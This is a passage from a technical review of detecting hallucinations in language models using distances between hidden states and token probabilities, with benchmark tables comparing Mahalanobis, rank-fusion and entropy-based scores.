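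Most researchers in this area also have a different aim, which is to predict false answers rather than detect foreign inputs. Kang and colleagues define a hallucination as content that is factually incorrect or has no basis in the text supplied with the prompt. They link it to epistemic uncertainty, because a model is more likely to make something up where it lacks knowledge. But distance from familiar text can predict hallucinations only if it also indicates a lack of knowledge.

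### Hidden states as features

The features are the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) describes how each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's vector. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.6 million numbers, which a detector has to reduce to one score.

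### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate. Ren had proposed this distance for classifiers a year earlier. The models had known training sets, so "in-domain" still had a clear meaning. The method averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of a text, which gives one vector per text. Since there are no classes, it fits a single normal distribution to the in-domain vectors. For summaries, it fits a second one to C4, a large collection of web text, and subtracts the distance to the second distribution from the distance to the first. A positive score means a text lies further from the training data than from general web text.

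The summarisation model was trained on BBC news articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing other sources from BBC articles. Perplexity, a standard measure, is low when the model assigns high probabilities to its own output tokens.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
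|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more typical than the BBC articles. The last row comes from a logistic regression that separates in-domain vectors from C4 vectors, similar to how Steinwart and colleagues separated data from a reference distribution. This classifier detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles best, but gave news and dialogues similar scores. The relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and dialogues, which is more useful for deciding when a summary is still worth producing.

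The relative distance failed on legal texts in a translation model, with AUROCs of 0.389 for the input and 0.355 for the output. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, so they may not have been atypical even though they came from a different source.

Detecting inputs from other sources is also a different task from predicting poor summaries. Perplexity predicted summary quality reasonably well for in-domain articles, but for inputs from other sources, combining it with the distance worked much better.

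### From averaged states to single tokens

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for measuring uncertainty in language models, offers the plain and relative distances for text generation in general, along with robust density estimation. This last method first reduces the averaged vectors to fewer dimensions, which helps because 1,000 answers are too few for an invertible covariance matrix over 4,096 numbers. It then estimates the covariance matrix from the most tightly clustered examples, so that a few outliers can't inflate it.

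*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) uses the same three scores. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that these scores did much worse than trivial baselines at identifying bad answers.

Averaging the hidden states before computing the distance can hide unusual tokens. Suppose the hidden states are single numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an answer consists of two tokens with states −3 and 3. Their average is 0, so the answer appears typical. If we instead average the squared distances of the two tokens from the mean, we get 9.

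Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compute a distance for every token:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and keep the hidden states of all tokens in the answers that are correct or good enough.
2. For each layer, compute the mean and covariance matrix of these states.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance in each layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
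4. Reduce these numbers to ten, and feed them to a linear regression that has learned to predict answer quality from other labelled answers.

The relative version also subtracts each token's distance to a background distribution. Keeping only good answers in step 1 was essential, and raised the results by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the data sets. The scale is like that of the crystal tests, and runs from 0 for random rejection to 1 for ideal rejection. The older scores from averaged states were mostly close to zero or below.

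The next table uses this scale for Llama 3.1 8B. "Token distances" are the relative version after the regression. The last two columns combine them with the probability of the whole answer in different ways.

| Data set | Answer probability | Token distances | Both, in the regression | Both, by rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
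| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

Distances helped most on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On trivia, adding them improved little on using the answer's probability alone. The large gain on MMLU did not carry over to a second model, Gemma 2 9B, where adding distances lowered the score from 0.784 to 0.769. The method adds 5% to 8% to the running time, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers and compare them.

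These results don't show that false answers are atypical. A regression trained on labelled mistakes can give a layer's distance a negative weight, so that a smaller distance raises the predicted chance of a mistake. A detector fitted only to in-domain inputs can't learn how distance relates to mistakes.

### Combining distances with probabilities by rank

A distance and a probability have different units, so adding them directly makes little sense. Rank fusion instead replaces each score with its percentile among the training answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) take the unweighted average of the percentiles for log perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

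Suppose two answers have these scores:

| | Log-perplexity | Percentile | Distance | Percentile | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.2 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.40 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.500 |

The plain average of the raw numbers is 30.6 for A and 32.2 for B, so B looks more suspicious, but only because distances are larger numbers. Rank fusion reverses the order because A's tokens were less probable than those of 95% of the training answers, while both distances are unremarkable.

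Percentiles also discard information. An answer slightly further away than every training answer gets a percentile of 1, and so does an answer ten times as far away. If all new answers lie beyond the training answers, the distance no longer affects their ranking.

In the version that Vazhentsev and colleagues use, an answer counts as in-domain if its score from the token distances is below a threshold, and the fused score then depends only on the rank of the answer's probability. Otherwise, the fused score is a weighted average of the two ranks, with the weight and the thresholds tuned on labelled answers. The reasoning is the same as in DDU, which uses the class probabilities only where the feature density is high.

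### Forty-six estimators and four kinds of hallucination

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty estimators on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, which date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. They chose these models because they used RAGTruth, a data set in which people had marked the unsupported passages in these models' answers. The answers summarise or draw on supplied documents, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it.

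The other three tasks have no supplied documents. PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions, LongWiki of questions that call for long answers, and NonExistentRefusal of questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. Another language model judged these answers. Each task had 1,000 training questions, which served as the reference set for the distance scores, and about 2,000 test questions.

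The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the three models, for separating hallucinated or poor answers from good ones. Claim-conditioned probability is a variant that uses only the alternative tokens that would preserve or contradict the meaning.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
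| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis, rank fusion | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

No distance score did noticeably better than chance on any task. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, the plain and relative distances each ranked among the five worst estimators 10 times, and robust density estimation did so 7 times.

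The probability scores were better but far from reliable, and part of their success on RAGTruth came from answer length. The answer probability multiplies one factor per token, so longer answers get lower probabilities, and longer answers also contained more hallucinations. With Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of the answers to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, the answer probability still helped detect hallucinations for Mistral 7B, but it was near or below chance for both Llama models.

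Rank fusion gave the same averages as perplexity alone, so the distance had practically no effect. The reference set may have been too small. When a covariance matrix is estimated from 1,000 vectors with 4,096 entries, all 1,000 lie at almost exactly the same Mahalanobis distance from their mean. New answers can then all fall on the same side of that value and get the same percentile, so perplexity alone determines their order. If this happened, the result isn't evidence against rank fusion with a better distance.

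### Why false answers can look typical

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers need not be atypical, because they come from the same model as the correct ones. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not the 0.27 on RAGTruth, which means that hallucinated answers usually looked more typical than correct ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.73, above the best average of any estimator on RAGTruth.

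The reference set may explain the results on NonExistentRefusal. Llama 2 7B wrongly accepted the question's premise in 96% of the test cases and Mistral 7B in 94%. If their training answers were similar, the reference distribution consisted mostly of hallucinations, and correct refusals were atypical. The Mahalanobis AUROCs for these two models were 0.18 and 0.26. Llama 2 13B accepted the premise in 83% of cases, and the three-model average implies an AUROC of about 0.6 for it. Reversing the score would therefore have improved detection for the first two models but worsened it for Llama 2 13B.

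Balachandran found the same kind of error with scanned documents, where a detector treated memos as familiar because its reference set contained them. The error also fits Vazhentsev and colleagues' finding that keeping only good answers in the reference set improves the results considerably.

Length may again explain the result on RAGTruth. When we average the hidden states of a long answer, the deviations of individual tokens tend to cancel, so the average lies closer to the mean. Long answers, which contained the most hallucinations, would then look typical.

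### What counts as in-domain for a general model

The in-domain inputs for a model that summarises BBC articles are BBC articles, but for a general model they would be all the text it trained on. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue against using all this text because it is vast and usually not public, and because the model might perform badly on parts of it. A small distance to the training text would therefore not mean that the answer was likely to be right.

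When the reference set consists of correct answers, the distance measures how much a new answer resembles them. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but the distance is no longer a surrogate for the in-domain density p(x).

The background text also represents something different for a general model. C4 stood for everything outside the BBC summariser's training domain, but for a general model trained on web pages, it is probably closer to the real training data than a benchmark's questions are. Subtracting the distance to C4 then leaves mainly a measure of how well an answer fits the benchmark's topics and format.

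A reference set taken from one kind of question may not work for another. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on all data sets except one and testing on the remaining one. On TruthfulQA, the regression with distances and answer probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of the probability alone. Rank fusion did better, at 0.283, probably because it relies on the probability whenever the distance score is low. On MMLU, rank fusion scored higher when MMLU was left out of training (0.770) than when it was included (0.609), so its tuning may be somewhat erratic.

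Ha and Vo found a similar problem with supervised probes trained to separate correct from incorrect answers. With Llama 2 7B, a probe trained and tested on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.72. A probe trained on RACE, which tests reading comprehension, reached 0.66 on MMLU, and one trained on SWAG, which tests common sense, reached only 0.55. Adding token probabilities and entropies to the hidden states usually helped on new tasks, but sometimes made the results worse. In some of the failures, the probe gave these extra features too little weight.

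A score without a reference set avoids the question of what is in-domain. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, measure how widely the hidden states of a single answer spread out. If H is the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of the answer's T tokens in one layer, and K = HHᵀ contains their inner products, the spread is

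S = −log(‖K‖² / tr(K)²) / log T

where ‖K‖² is the sum of all squared entries and tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal ones. For two hidden states of equal length, S is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The method averages S over all layers. The idea is that the states stay close to a few directions when the model retrieves a fact it has stored, and drift when it has no such fact.

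Medina and colleagues multiply a measure of token uncertainty by 1 + S. Across three models and six benchmarks, the product matched or beat the other methods that need no labels. In one test with trivia questions, S was high for many wrong answers that had low token entropy. But S can't exceed 1, so the factor can at most double the token uncertainty, and the combined score stays close to zero if the model is almost certain of every token in a false answer.

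### Familiar questions with false answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of a minor politician. The training text contains many questions and sentences of this form, so the hidden states look ordinary. If the text never mentioned this politician's birth year, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to store, the model may still produce a plausible year. A wrong year also looks much like the right one, which would explain why the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA.

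As with the account numbers and dog owners, the input has many neighbours, but they carry no information about its label. Common misconceptions are worse for a distance score, because the training text may contain the false answer more often than the true one, which would make the false answer more typical.

A language model can answer an unusual question correctly. If someone asks for 12 times 11 in the style of a ship's log, few training texts resemble the request, but the model can still give the correct answer, 132. A rule learned from ordinary examples still applies, as with the electronic component at 500 °C. A distance score flags such a question whether or not the rule holds, so the warning is useful only if unusual questions also tend to get worse answers. This was plausible for the BBC summariser, because articles from other publishers could lead it to output a copyright notice.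 For a general model, the quality of an answer also depends on which facts the model has stored and which rules it has learned. Neither the density of the questions nor the distance to earlier answers measures this directly.
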